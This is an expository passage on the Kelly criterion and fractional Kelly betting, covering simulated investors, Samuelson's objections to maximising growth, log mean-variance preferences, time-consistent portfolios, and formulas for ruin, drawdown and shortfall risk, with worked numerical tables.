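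Other measures of risk also change how a gambler divides the money. Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, considers a bookmaker who takes a cut and a gambler who limits the chance of deep drawdowns by requiring the average of W^(−λ) to be at most one, where W is the factor by which capital changes in one race and the positive number λ sets how strict the limit is. Under a mild condition on the odds, the constrained gambler backs the same horses as the Kelly gambler but does not reduce every stake by the same proportion.

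Suppose λ = 1 and the Kelly gambler would end up with twice the cash they hold back if one horse wins and four times if another does. The gains above cash are in the ratio 1 to 3, which fractional Kelly would preserve. As the constraint tightens, the multiples shrink towards their square roots, 1.41 and 2. The ratio of the gains falls towards 1 to 2.4, so the gambler cuts the bet with the bigger gain proportionally more.

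### Simulated investors

The formulas describe averages over many rounds, and investors have a limited number of years. Ziemba and MacLean simulate 3,000 investors who each invest for 40 years and choose once a year between US shares and Treasury bills. Shares return 10.2% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20.3%, as they did from 1926 to 2001, and bills return a steady 3.9%. The Kelly portfolio holds 1.53 times the investor's capital in shares. Ziemba and MacLean test six fixed holdings, from 0.4 to 2.4 times capital. The average results fit a starting capital of 1,000, and on that basis the outcomes are:

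| Fraction of Kelly | Mean final capital | Worst final capital | Investors who end ahead | Investors with over 10 times the start | Investors with over 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 12,110 | 2,368 | 3,000 | 1,698 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 30,937 | 701 | 2,996 | 2,276 | 132 |
| 0.78 | 76,574 | −4,970 | 2,954 | 2,273 | 575 |
| 1.05 | 182,645 | −133,456 | 2,779 | 2,112 | 838 |
| 1.31 | 416,383 | −6,862,763 | 2,409 | 1,794 | 877 |
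| 1.57 | 895,952 | −102,513,724 | 1,875 | 1,375 | 751 |

The rows for 0.52 and 1.05 are close to half and full Kelly. Full Kelly produces six times the mean final capital of half Kelly, and six times as many investors multiply their money by more than a hundred. But 221 of the 3,000 full-Kelly investors end with less than they started with, compared with 4 at half Kelly. The half-Kelly investors are also more likely to multiply their money by ten.

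MacLean, Thorp and colleagues (2011) simulated three investment situations in *Medium Term Simulations of The Full Kelly and Fractional Kelly Investment Strategies* and reported a "great superiority" of full Kelly and strategies close to it over longer horizons. In the shares-and-bills example, that superiority appears in the mean and the largest fortunes, but an investor who wants to retire with ten times their savings would do better at half Kelly, even after 40 years.

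The negative amounts arise because the simulated yearly returns are normally distributed, so investors who borrow can lose more than they have in one very bad year. The Kelly fraction here comes from the continuous-time formula, which assumes continuous rebalancing, but these investors rebalance only once a year. More frequent rebalancing would reduce the damage at high stakes.

This also affects how well g and v predict the results. If log capital is treated as normal, the continuous-time formulas imply that about 4 or 5 of the 3,000 investors end behind at 0.52 of Kelly, and 4 do in the simulation. At 1.05 of Kelly, the formulas imply about 135, but 221 end behind in the simulation. Ziemba and MacLean's plots also show much worse bad outcomes than a normal distribution of log capital would produce, at every fraction they plot except 0.52.

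Ziemba and MacLean also describe a trial with real money. Ziemba and a partner, John Swetye, started with $5,000 and bet a total of $1.5 million on racehorses to finish in the first two or three. The bets lost 7%, but the tracks' rebates averaged 9%, leaving a profit of about $30,000 at full Kelly. Half and one-third Kelly would have given slightly smoother results but less money at the end.

Fractional Kelly also protects a gambler who has overestimated their edge. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) treats half Kelly on a raw estimate of the edge as full Kelly on an estimate halved to allow for error. The possibility of error is therefore a reason to bet less, even for someone who does not mind fluctuation.

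## Whether a rational investor should care about this variance

A gambler who knows the odds exactly has no estimation error to guard against, so any reason to bet less than Kelly must be a dislike of fluctuation itself. The objective g − γ·v expresses that dislike by subtracting a penalty γ·v from the growth rate g. Hakobyan and Lototsky call it the "asymptotic ridge coefficient", after ridge regression, in which a statistician adds a quadratic penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. The name explains what the penalty does, but not why a gambler should adopt it.

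The usual argument for caring about this variance assumes a long horizon. After many independent rounds, log capital is nearly normal, and a normal distribution depends only on its mean and variance. A gambler with a long horizon therefore needs to consider only the growth rate g and its variance v, and decide how much growth to give up for lower variance.

Log capital becomes nearly normal, but economists have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational investor should therefore care about its variance. The answer depends on what the investor wants from the money.

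### Samuelson's objection to maximising growth

The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility, in which a person attaches a value to each possible amount of money and prefers the gamble with the highest average value. It rests on a theorem, explained in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013), that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of coherence acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A rule such as g − γ·v lacks this support unless someone derives it from a utility function or from other assumptions about preferences.

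The usual utility functions for compounding capital are the power utilities C^λ/λ, with λ below 1. They include the logarithm as the limit λ → 0. With independent rounds and fixed stakes, the average of Cₙ^λ is C₀^λ times the nth power of E[A^λ]. The gambler therefore values n rounds as much as a sure capital of

C₀ · e^(n·h), where h = (1/λ) ln E[A^λ]

The sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and h is the growth rate of that amount. The best stakes are those that maximise h, and they are the same for any number of rounds n.

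Paul Samuelson did more than any other economist to turn the profession against Kelly's strategy. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) grants that the Kelly investor will almost certainly end up richer than investors who use other strategies. That does not make Kelly's stakes best for everyone, or even nearly best, however long the sequence. They are suboptimal at every horizon for an investor with any power utility other than the logarithm.

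Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reproduces an example from Samuelson's letters. In each period a share pays either 4 or 0.25 for every dollar invested, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Tom has utility √C (λ = ½), Dick has ln C and Harriet has −1/C (λ = −1). Tom invests all his money in the share, Dick half and Harriet two ninths.

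Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy him. To her, her own portfolio is worth a sure gain of 11% per period, while Dick's is worth a sure gain of zero, so copying him is as bad as losing a tenth of her capital every period. Over ten periods, her own plan is worth a sure 2.87 times her starting capital to her, and Dick's is worth only the starting capital. Dick has about a 96% chance of being richer than Harriet after 100 periods, but she can know this and still be right to refuse, because she cares a great deal about how poor she might be in the other cases.

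Samuelson's paper also covers utilities that are bounded above and finite at zero wealth. No fixed stake is optimal for these. The best plan usually takes more risk than Kelly's when wealth is low and less when it is high.

Ziemba accepts the theory. He simulates a Kelly gambler who makes 700 bets, each with an average return of 14%. In the worst of 1,000 trials, $1,000 shrinks to $18, while in 166 trials it grows more than a hundredfold. He argues that this is no reason to avoid using the strategy with care, since nobody who understood it had claimed that it maximises every utility function.

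Harriet dislikes risk more than Dick does, and she accepts lower growth for a smoother path. Her preferences are a good argument for g − γ·v only if v measures what she dislikes.

### Why the later terms do not fade

The certainty-equivalent growth rate h has an exact expansion in powers of λ:

h = g + λv/2 + λ²κ₃/6 + λ³κ₄/24 + …

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of ln A. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance. The third measures skew and is negative if bad surprises tend to be larger than good ones. For a normal distribution, every cumulant after the variance is zero.

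If the series stopped after two terms, a power-utility gambler would be maximising g − γ·v with λ = −2γ. It stops there only if ln A is normal. For the coin that wins three times in four, with Kelly's stake of half the capital, κ₃ is −0.124 and the series gives:

| λ | g + λv/2 | With the κ₃ term | Exact value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| −1 | 0.018 | −0.003 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.095 | −0.178 | −0.144 |

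The zero at λ = −1 follows from the identity that the average of e^(−W) is 1 for Kelly's stakes at fair odds, so somebody with Harriet's utility is always indifferent between a Kelly bet and no bet.

The two-term formula does not become more accurate with more tosses. The cumulants of independent terms add, so every cumulant of log capital grows in proportion to the number of tosses n, and so does the error in the logarithm of the certainty equivalent. After 100 tosses of Kelly's bets, the formula gives a gambler with λ = −1 a certainty equivalent of 5.8 times the starting capital. The true certainty equivalent is the starting capital.

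This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which concerns typical deviations, of the order of √n, while the average of 1/C depends on far rarer ones. In 100 tosses the typical gambler wins about 75, but more than half of the average of 1/C comes from gamblers who win 50 or fewer. About one gambler in 15 million does this badly, whereas the normal approximation gives about one in 130 million. This error is too small to see in a plot of the distribution, but it matters to Harriet because she minds extreme poverty so much.

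Merton and Samuelson (1974) made this objection in general form in *Fallacy of the Log-Normal Approximation to Optimal Portfolio Decision Making*. They write that the argument for the log mean-variance criterion manipulates a double limit, letting the number of rounds go to infinity to get a normal distribution and then calculating expected utility as if that distribution had applied all along. Expected utilities calculated from the lognormal approximation differ systematically from the true ones.

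Two bets can have the same growth rate and variance but be worth very different amounts to an investor. The Kelly bet on the coin multiplies capital by 1.5 with probability ¾ and by 0.5 with probability ¼. A second bet, with many small losses and a few large gains, multiplies it by 0.866 with probability ¾ and by 2.598 with probability ¼. The second bet is the mirror image of the first in logarithms, so both have g = 0.131 and v = 0.226, and g − γ·v ranks them equally for every γ. But to Harriet, 100 rounds of the coin bet are worth 1 times her starting capital, while 100 rounds of the second bet are worth about 47 times.

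### Where the approximation is good

Merton and Samuelson also describe a limit in which the lognormal approach is sound. They divide a fixed horizon into m independent intervals and let m grow. The swing in each interval shrinks like 1/√m, so its third cumulant shrinks like m^(−3/2), and the sum of all m third cumulants is of order 1/√m, which goes to zero. The variance of each interval is of order 1/m, so the total variance does not go to zero.

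The two-term formula is more accurate for a weaker coin that wins 55% of the time. The Kelly stake is then 10% of capital, and about 2,600 tosses give the same growth as 100 tosses of the stronger coin. At λ = −1, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of 1.07 times the starting capital, compared with 5.8 times for the stronger coin. The true value is 1 in both cases.

In continuous trading with constant returns and volatility, maximising g − γ·v is exactly the same as maximising power utility with λ = −2γ, because log capital is normal at every moment and the series therefore stops after the variance. The optimal portfolio is the fraction 1/(1 + 2γ) of the Kelly portfolio, which Davis and Lleo write as 1/(1 − λ) in *Fractional Kelly Strategies in Continuous Time*.

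They also show that the match fails when expected returns depend on something that changes, such as the interest rate. A power-utility investor then adds a portfolio that hedges against those changes, so Kelly plus cash is no longer optimal unless the two sources of noise are uncorrelated. The hedge is small in their example. At λ = −2 with ten years to go, the hedging portfolio has a short position in the stock of about 1.2% of its money, while the full Kelly portfolio has 150% of its money in the stock.

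Even for the strong coin, g − γ·v is a better guide to action than to value. Setting γ = −λ/2 leads to these stakes:

| λ | γ | Best stake for power utility | Best stake for g − γ·v | Loss in h from using the second stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.3% |
| −2 | 1 | 0.181 | 0.198 | 1% |
| −10 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 3.3% |

The log mean-variance gambler stakes a little too much in each case, because v does not reflect the negative skew. The loss is slight in any one round but accumulates, and after 1,000 tosses a gambler with λ = −1 has given up about a fifth of the certainty equivalent. Samuelson's claim that a fixed rule never becomes a good approximation holds for this rule too, because the gap between the resulting values grows without limit even though the stakes are close to the right ones.

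When there are several bets, maximizing power utility also divides the money in nearly the way that minimizes variance for a given growth rate. In the three-horse race with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and odds of three for one on every horse, a gambler with λ = −1 stakes 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263 of the money. The resulting growth fluctuates only about 0.1% more than the least possible for its average rate, compared with nearly 1% more for half Kelly.

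### Preferences about growth instead of wealth

Defenders of the criterion can also reply by giving up utility of final wealth. Nils Hakansson proposed in 1971 that investors should look at the mean and variance of their average compound return over N periods. The average compound factor is (C_N/C₀)^(1/N), so maximising its expected value is the same as maximising expected power utility with λ = 1/N. On the coin that wins three times in four, the resulting stake is 0.8 of capital for two rounds, 0.54 for ten and 0.504 for a hundred, approaching Kelly's 0.5.

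*Compound-Return Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Never Risk Ruin* counts it as a strength that a criterion about growth implies a sensible utility function in every period, and reports that, for large N, power utilities closely reproduce all the portfolios that are efficient in the mean and variance of average compound return. The three-horse race supports this. Samuelson called the criterion arbitrary, and the stakes show why, since the utility function it implies changes with the number of rounds and an investor's preferences about retirement money need not.

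In a reply that Ziemba quotes, Harry Markowitz explains the disagreement. As the game gets longer, Kelly's rule is optimal in the limit if the investor's utility function for the achieved growth rate stays the same, but it never becomes optimal if the utility function for final wealth stays the same.

Markowitz's distinction leaves the variance penalty in an awkward position. Let U be a fixed utility function of the finite-time growth rate, which has mean g and variance v/n. For large n, the gambler values it as much as a sure growth rate of about

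g + (U″/2U′) · v/n

with both derivatives taken at g. The skew enters only at order 1/n², so mean and variance really are all that matters. But the weight on v is also divided by n, and over a long horizon the penalty disappears along with the skew. To keep a constant weight γ over any number of rounds, the gambler must have a constant aversion to swings in log capital. That is power utility, and there the skew stays as well. A long horizon therefore cannot justify a permanent penalty on v while also justifying neglect of everything beyond v. Only small steps can do both.

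David Luenberger found a way around this by dropping expected utility. *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite* had already shown, according to its abstract, that maximising the expected logarithm each period is best if utility depends only on the tail of the sequence of capitals, which is whatever remains after deleting any finite number of early periods. Luenberger's *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (1993) starts from preferences over deterministic infinite sequences of wealth and assumes that only the tail counts. It then extends these preferences to random sequences by treating two sequences as equivalent if they are equal with probability one. Under suitable conditions, what Luenberger calls a "simple" utility depends only on g. A "compound" utility, which first subtracts the trend n·g from log capital, depends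 on g and v.

The law of the iterated logarithm shows one way the variance v can be determined from a single infinite history. With probability one, log capital keeps returning to about √(2·v·n·ln ln n) above its trend and to the same distance below it, so someone who watched forever could calculate v from the size of these swings. The swings show no skew because they are only slightly larger than √n, where the normal approximation works.

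The result supports ranking strategies by g and v, but it doesn't fully justify the formula g − γ·v, for two reasons. First, it shows that preferences are some function of g and v, but not which function. A gambler who judges a history by its highest points will like variance, while one who judges it by its lowest points will dislike it. Similarly, Ziemba notes that in Luenberger's theory an investor whose growth rate is zero prefers more variance. Second, a person with tail preferences doesn't care about anything that happens in the next thousand years. Markowitz conceded that a portfolio that does better in the long run need not be right for an investor with a finite life and imminent spending needs.

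*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives a mean-variance rule from different assumptions. It considers someone who values every lottery by its sure equivalent. The two main assumptions are that spreading a lottery out around its mean never raises its value, and that the value of two independent lotteries together is the sum of their separate values. Together they imply that the value is the mean minus a constant times the variance. For log capital, where independent rounds add, this is g − γ·v.

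The certainty-equivalent growth rate h also seems to meet both conditions, since it penalizes spread and adds up over independent rounds. It falls outside the theorem only because the theorem requires a finite value for lotteries with quite heavy tails, and a power-utility gambler values some of these at minus infinity. So the argument for the variance depends on whether a rational person may regard a thin but long tail of disasters as infinitely bad. Harriet does, and her view is consistent with the axioms of expected utility.

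### When the penalty rejects free money

The same work also contains a result that counts against using the variance. If its assumption about spread is replaced by the assumption that a lottery is never worth less than another when it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level, then the mean is the only additive measure of a lottery's value. For log capital, the mean is Kelly's g. A rule that penalizes the variance v must therefore sometimes rank a better lottery below a worse one.

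It is easy to find a case. Suppose someone offers the gambler a free ticket that multiplies capital by eˣ with probability ½ and otherwise changes nothing. Then g = x/2 and v = x²/4, so the score is

g − γ·v = x/2 − γx²/4

which is negative if x is greater than 2/γ. With γ = 1, the gambler refuses a free half-chance of multiplying their capital by eight. With γ = ½, the weight that corresponds to half Kelly, they accept a half-chance of fifty times their capital and refuse a half-chance of sixty. If the penalty is on the standard deviation, the score is (1 − a)·x/2, so a gambler with a risk weight a above 1 refuses every ticket of this kind, however small the prize. No expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would refuse any of them.

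Markowitz's original criterion has the same defect. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) gives an example in which an investor improves the ratio of mean to standard deviation by giving away part of the winnings. The proposed repair is to let the investor set aside any non-negative amount and apply the mean-variance score to the rest. When this is applied to log capital, the gambler no longer refuses the free ticket. However, the gambler counts a gain in log capital of at most 1/γ, so every ticket with a larger prize is worth 1/(4γ). With γ = 1, that is equivalent to a sure gain of 28%, whether the ticket multiplies capital by three or by a million.

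In the horse race at fair odds, the defect never affects the choice of stakes. The condition for efficient stakes can be written as

bₓ/pₓ = 1 − 2γ(Wₓ − g)

where Wₓ is the growth of log capital when horse x wins. The right side is the marginal value of a little more log capital in that outcome. Since the stakes are positive, so is the marginal value, and the gambler at the optimum would be glad of more money whichever horse won. The criterion misjudges some strategies that the gambler could choose, but the one it selects is also optimal for an ordinary utility function that rises with wealth.

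Bets with unlimited gains lack this protection. Hakobyan and Lototsky give an extreme example, a bet with an infinite mean return. Its return is η² − 1, where η has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. At the Kelly fraction of ½, a round can at worst halve the capital, but its possible gain is unlimited. The growth-rate variance is π²/3 ≈ 3.3, and seven ninths of it comes from rounds that do better than average.

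A gambler who penalises this variance mostly penalises good luck. Hakobyan and Lototsky's formulas for small stakes show that a weight well below their γ = 1 is enough to stop all betting. As the stake f shrinks, g approaches 2√f and v approaches 8 ln 2 · √f, so betting stops once γ exceeds 1/(4 ln 2) ≈ 0.36, which includes the γ = ½ of half Kelly.

Staking 1% of capital on this bet risks at most 1% per round and gives a mean growth rate of 0.18, but the gambler with γ = ½ turns it down. Harriet, whose utility corresponds to the same γ when wealth is lognormal, stakes about 15% of her capital and values each round as much as a sure gain of 21%. She is cautious by any ordinary standard, and the variance misrepresents her attitude to risk.

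A gambler who can write down the distribution of returns can avoid the problem by using h = (1/λ) ln E[A^λ], which takes no more work to calculate than g and v. It gives losses more weight than gains, and maximizing it never means turning down a bet that cannot lose. The variance is more useful when only a mean and a variance are known, or when each round changes capital by a few per cent at most.

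### Plans that the gambler will want to change

Expected utility has a further property that the variance lacks. A plan that maximises it at the start still maximises it halfway through, whatever has happened in the meantime. A plan that minimises variance may not. Czichowsky (2010), in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*, traces the trouble to the formula for total variance. For log capital after two rounds it reads

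Var[ln C₂] = E[variance left after round 1] + Var[mean expected after round 1]

The second term depends on how the gambler plans to bet in round 2. Before the first toss, they can plan later bets that offset the luck of that toss. Once the coin has landed, the result is no longer uncertain, so the reason for that part of the plan is gone.

For two tosses of the coin that wins three times in four, with γ = 1, the plan that maximises the score for both tosses together stakes 0.21 of capital first, then 0.17 after a win or 0.25 after a loss. Betting more after a loss raises expected growth when capital is behind, and betting less after a win lowers it when capital is ahead, so the two branches end closer together. But after the first toss, the score for the second toss alone is highest at a stake of 0.20, whether the gambler won or lost. A gambler who has just lost will therefore want to bet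 less than the plan requires.

*Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* describes three ways to respond, which go back to the economist Robert Strotz. A naive gambler makes a new plan at every step and never carries one out. A precommitted gambler sticks to the original plan, knowing that it will later look wrong. A sophisticated gambler expects to change their mind and chooses today's stake as the best reply to what their future selves will do. In the two-toss example, the naive gambler stakes 0.21 and then 0.20, and the sophisticated gambler stakes 0.20 both times. Precommitment raises the score by only about 2% here.

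When rounds are independent and identical, the sophisticated gambler chooses a fixed stake anyway, so the inconsistency does no harm. It becomes a problem when market conditions change. Czichowsky works backwards from the final date, so that each decision takes the later ones as given. This method works for the variance of wealth in very general markets, and Czichowsky proves that the solutions for separate trading dates converge to the solution for continuous trading.

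Dai, Jin, Kou and Xu (2021) apply the mean-variance criterion to log returns in *A Dynamic Mean-Variance Analysis for Log Returns* and look for time-consistent policies. Their investors put more money into risky assets as they get richer, and they invest a larger share of their wealth in those assets when the horizon is longer. If investors can trade away every source of risk, the model links directly to power utility, as the calculation for continuous trading would suggest.

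In November 2025, *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* extended the approach to markets where investors cannot hedge every risk. Its investor maximises an exponential utility of the log return minus a multiple of that return's variance. An exponential function of log wealth is a power of wealth, so the first part is already an ordinary power utility with its own aversion to fluctuation. The second part charges for fluctuation again. Close to the horizon, the investor holds the fraction

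c = 1/(1 − λ + 2γ)

of the Kelly portfolio, where λ comes from the utility and γ from the variance. For example, an investor with λ = −1 and γ = ½ holds a third of the Kelly portfolio, although either aversion alone would lead to a half.

The paper proves that a time-consistent strategy exists if shocks to share prices are independent of those to market conditions, or if the investor's position sizes are limited. For weakly correlated shocks, it constructs an approximate strategy whose error is proportional to the square of the correlation. When the shocks are independent, the share of wealth in the risky asset rises slightly as the horizon approaches, whereas it stays constant in the model of Dai and colleagues.

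## How well the variance predicts ruin, drawdown and shortfall

A gambler with no utility function in mind may still fear particular losses, such as having too little money when a debt is due or ever losing half their savings. The probability of each depends on a different combination of the growth-rate variance v and the mean growth rate g.

### Being short on a set date

Suppose a gambler starts with C₀ and needs more than K after n rounds. Log capital is then roughly normal, with mean ln C₀ + n·g and standard deviation s√n. The chance of ending at or below K is therefore about Φ(X), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z and

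X = (ln(K/C₀) − n·g)/(s√n)

If K is the starting sum, the logarithm is zero and X = −(g/s)√n, so for a given n the chance of being behind depends only on the ratio g/s. For any other K, the logarithm becomes negligible once n is much larger than |ln(K/C₀)|/g, the time the trend takes to move between C₀ and K.

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers 10,000 even-money bets on a coin that wins 51% of the time. The Kelly stake, 2% of capital, leaves a gambler with a 15.9% chance of being behind at the end. Stakes of 1% and 3% have almost the same growth rate as each other, but the chances of being behind are 6.7% and 30.9%.

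The approximation also does well against the 700-bet simulation that Ziemba uses in *The Capital Growth Theory of Investment* to show the rewards and risks of Kelly betting. The odds range from even money to 5 to 1. Together with the listed probabilities, they give g = 0.0040 and v = 0.0082 per bet for Kelly, and g = 0.0030 and v = 0.0021 for half Kelly.

| Outcome after 700 bets | Kelly, from g and v | Kelly, simulated | Half Kelly, from g and v | Half Kelly, simulated |
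|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 12% | 13% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Below half the starting sum | 7.1% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

It is less accurate for the largest fortunes. It predicts that 23% of Kelly gamblers will end with more than a hundred times their money, but 17% did.

### Maximising g/s

Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, argue that a population or an investor should minimise the chance of being below some small size at a late date, and that this means maximising the ratio g/s.

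One example is the cabbage butterfly, which can lay its eggs in two habitats. In the risky one, the population grows fivefold with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 grazing animals cut it to 0.005 of its size. In the other, it always falls to 0.7 of its size. The growth rate g is highest if the butterfly lays 62% of its eggs in the risky habitat, whereas the ratio of g to its standard deviation s is highest at 41%. Moving from 62% to 41% lowers g from 0.37 to 0.31 and s from 1.19 to 0.84. By the normal approximation, the chance that the population is smaller after 50 generations than at the start falls from about 1.4% to 0.5%.

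The second example is an even-money coin that wins 60% of the time. Kelly's stake is 20% of capital, but g/s is highest as the stake approaches zero, so Okabe and Yoshimura conclude that gambling is irrational by their measure. Hakobyan and Lototsky, who call g/s the "asymptotic Sharpe ratio", find the same for the coin that wins three times in four. They prove that as the stake shrinks, the ratio approaches the mean return of a single bet divided by its standard deviation. For the 60/40 coin this limit is 0.204, and the ratio falls to 0.153 at a 10% stake and 0.101 at Kelly's 20%.

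The conclusion about gambling doesn't hold, because the approximation behind it fails at very small stakes, which is where the criterion puts its optimum. The criterion leaves out the term ln(K/C₀), which is safe only if the number of tosses n is much larger than |ln(K/C₀)|/g, and g shrinks along with the stake. If K is half or double the starting sum, |ln(K/C₀)|/g is 34 tosses at the Kelly stake, 355 at a 1% stake and about 3,500 at a 0.1% stake. No value of n is therefore large enough for every stake.

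With the missing term restored, a gambler who never bets trivially has no chance of falling to K if K is below the starting sum, but is certain to fail to reach it if K is above the starting sum.

Suppose a gambler wants at least twice their starting money after 100 tosses of the 60/40 coin. At the Kelly stake they need 57 wins and have a 24% chance of failing. At any stake between about 10% and 14% they need only 56 wins and fail 18% of the time. At a 5% stake they fail 38% of the time, and at a 1% stake they need 85 wins, which practically never happens.

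The best stake has a simple approximate formula. For small stakes f at even money, g is about m·f − f²/2, where m is the mean return on a bet, and s is about f times the standard deviation of that return. Putting these into X and minimising gives

f ≈ √(2 ln(K/C₀)/n)

The edge m cancels out of the formula, which gives a best stake of 11.8% for doubling in 100 tosses. For doubling in 10,000 tosses of the 51% coin, the formula gives 1.18%, and Thorp reports that a computer search found 1.17%. The best stake approaches zero as the number of tosses grows, but it is above zero for any finite number.

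The butterfly result holds up better because laying every egg in the safe habitat shrinks the population by 30% a generation, so the optimum has to include some risk. The exact share still depends on the number of generations and on the population size that counts as extinction. If that size is a thousandth of the starting population, the full expression for X is lowest at a share of about 0.32 for 50 generations and 0.37 for 100.

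Wealth at a set date may also be the wrong thing to measure. On the 51% coin, the 1.17% stake has a 79% chance of having doubled the money at the end of the 10,000 tosses, compared with 74% for Kelly's 2%. Thorp puts the chances of having doubled it at some point along the way at 91.4% and 92.1%, so Kelly's stake is slightly better by that measure. The distinction matters more for losses, since a bankrupt gambler or an extinct population can't recover by the final date.

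### Ever falling to a low level

In continuous time, the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting capital has an exact formula. Let capital start at 1, so that log capital after time t is normal with mean g·t and variance v·t, and take a positive number d. The average of capital raised to the power −d is then

E[C^(−d)] = e^(−d·g·t + d²·v·t/2)

which stays at 1 for all t if d = 2g/v. With this d, C^(−d) is a fair game, and its average is still 1 if the gambler stops on first reaching x. Some gamblers do reach x, and for them C^(−d) equals x^(−d). The others never do. Their capital grows without limit and C^(−d) goes to zero. So the chance P of ever reaching x satisfies P·x^(−d) = 1, or

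P = x^(2g/v)

For fractional Kelly, the c(2 − c) rule for growth and the c² rule for variance turn the exponent 2g/v into c(2 − c)/c², which gives

P = x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly the chance of ever losing half the starting capital is 1/2, and at half Kelly it is 1/8. Thorp also gives the chance of reaching y times the starting capital before falling to x times it, which is (1 − x^d)/(1 − (x/y)^d).

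| Fraction of Kelly, c | Ever falling to half | Ever falling to a tenth | Doubling before halving | Growth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.00001% | 99% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 2.2% | 76% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 46% | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Thorp writes that most cautious gamblers find the losses at full Kelly uncomfortably frequent, and that most people he knows of strongly prefer something near half Kelly.

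Shortfall depends on g/s and drawdown on g/v, so the two measures can rank investments in opposite orders. Suppose one investment has g = 0.01 and s = 0.1 per period and another has g = 0.04 and s = 0.3. After 100 periods, the chance of being behind is 16% for the first and 9% for the second. But the chance of ever losing half the starting capital is 25% for the first and 54% for the second. The second is therefore better for someone saving for a fixed date, but not for someone whose lender will foreclose if the capital falls by half.

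Final results also understate the losses along the way in Ziemba's 700 bets. About 8% of the Kelly gamblers finished with less than half their money, but the drawdown formula implies that nearly half of them had been below that level at some point. For half Kelly, 1% finished below that level, and the formula implies that about one in eight had been below it at some point.

*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) proves that if the game ends at a ruin level and capital moves continuously, betting more than the Kelly stake near that level is never optimal, even though the gambler has little left to lose. It can be optimal only if a single loss can carry capital past the ruin level by more than the penalty for reaching it. This happens in a narrow range of cases where ruin is close and the penalty is small.

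### Limits on drawdown in discrete bets

Real bets move capital in jumps, and then x^(2g/v) is only an approximation. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, replace it with a guarantee. It rests on the constraint that Long applies to horse races. If the one-round factor A satisfies

E[A^(−d)] ≤ 1

then the chance of ever falling below x is less than x^d, for every x at once. The proof is the same as in continuous time, except that a jump can carry capital below x, which turns the equation into an inequality.

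For Kelly's stakes at fair odds, the average of 1/A is exactly 1, so the condition holds with d = 1 and the chance of ever falling to x is at most x. For the coin that wins three times in four, the chance of ever falling to half the starting bankroll is therefore at most 50%. The continuous formula gives 45%, and the true figure is about 44%.

The same condition shows where v is enough. For small d, Busseti and colleagues expand the logarithm of the average and find that the condition becomes

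d·v/2 ≤ g

which is a cap on the ratio of v to g, and is the continuous formula again. So a gambler who tolerates deep drawdowns can control them through g and v. For large d, only bets that can't lose satisfy the condition, and v has no role in that limit. A strict gambler cares about the size of the worst loss, however rare it is.

Busseti and colleagues test the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, a few of which multiply a stake by 0.2 or by 2. They want at most a 10% chance of falling below 70% of the starting capital, which means d = 6.46, and they simulate 10,000 runs of 100 rounds:

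| Strategy | Mean growth rate | Chance of falling below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.062 | 40% |
| Constrained, d = 6.46 | 0.043 | 7.3% |
| Constrained, d = 5.5 | 0.047 | 9.9% |
| Fractional Kelly, matched to 10% risk | about 0.035 | 10% |

The constrained bets grow wealth about a third faster than fractional Kelly at the same drawdown risk, because they spread the money over more of the bets. In a second test, with returns drawn from a mixture of two lognormal distributions, fractional Kelly does essentially as well as the constrained bets.

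Busseti and colleagues also try a shortcut that uses only the means, variances and covariances of the returns. In the first test, its growth rate at a 10% drawdown risk is 0.044, not far behind the full method. But this requires setting d to 2.8 instead of the intended 6.46. At 6.46, the drawdown risk is 2.5% and the growth rate is only 0.027. The shortcut finds decent bets, but the gambler can no longer use d to judge how much risk they are taking.

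### Other measures of security

Earlier work on security starts with the outcome the gambler fears. *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* pairs growth measures with security measures, such as the chance of ruin or of reaching a set fortune, and uses fractional Kelly to trade one against the other. Ziemba's table for blackjack players measures security by the chance of doubling before halving. Such measures depend on a specific level of capital, whereas v gives a swing that stops just short of bankruptcy the same weight as any other swing of the same size.

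None of these probabilities measures how large a shortfall is when it happens. In *Optimal capital growth with convex shortfall penalties*, MacLean, Zhao and Ziemba (2016) control the frequency and size of shortfalls separately. Their investor sets a path that wealth should stay above, limits the chance of falling below it, and subtracts a penalty from log wealth for any shortfall. The penalty is convex, so doubling the shortfall more than doubles the penalty.

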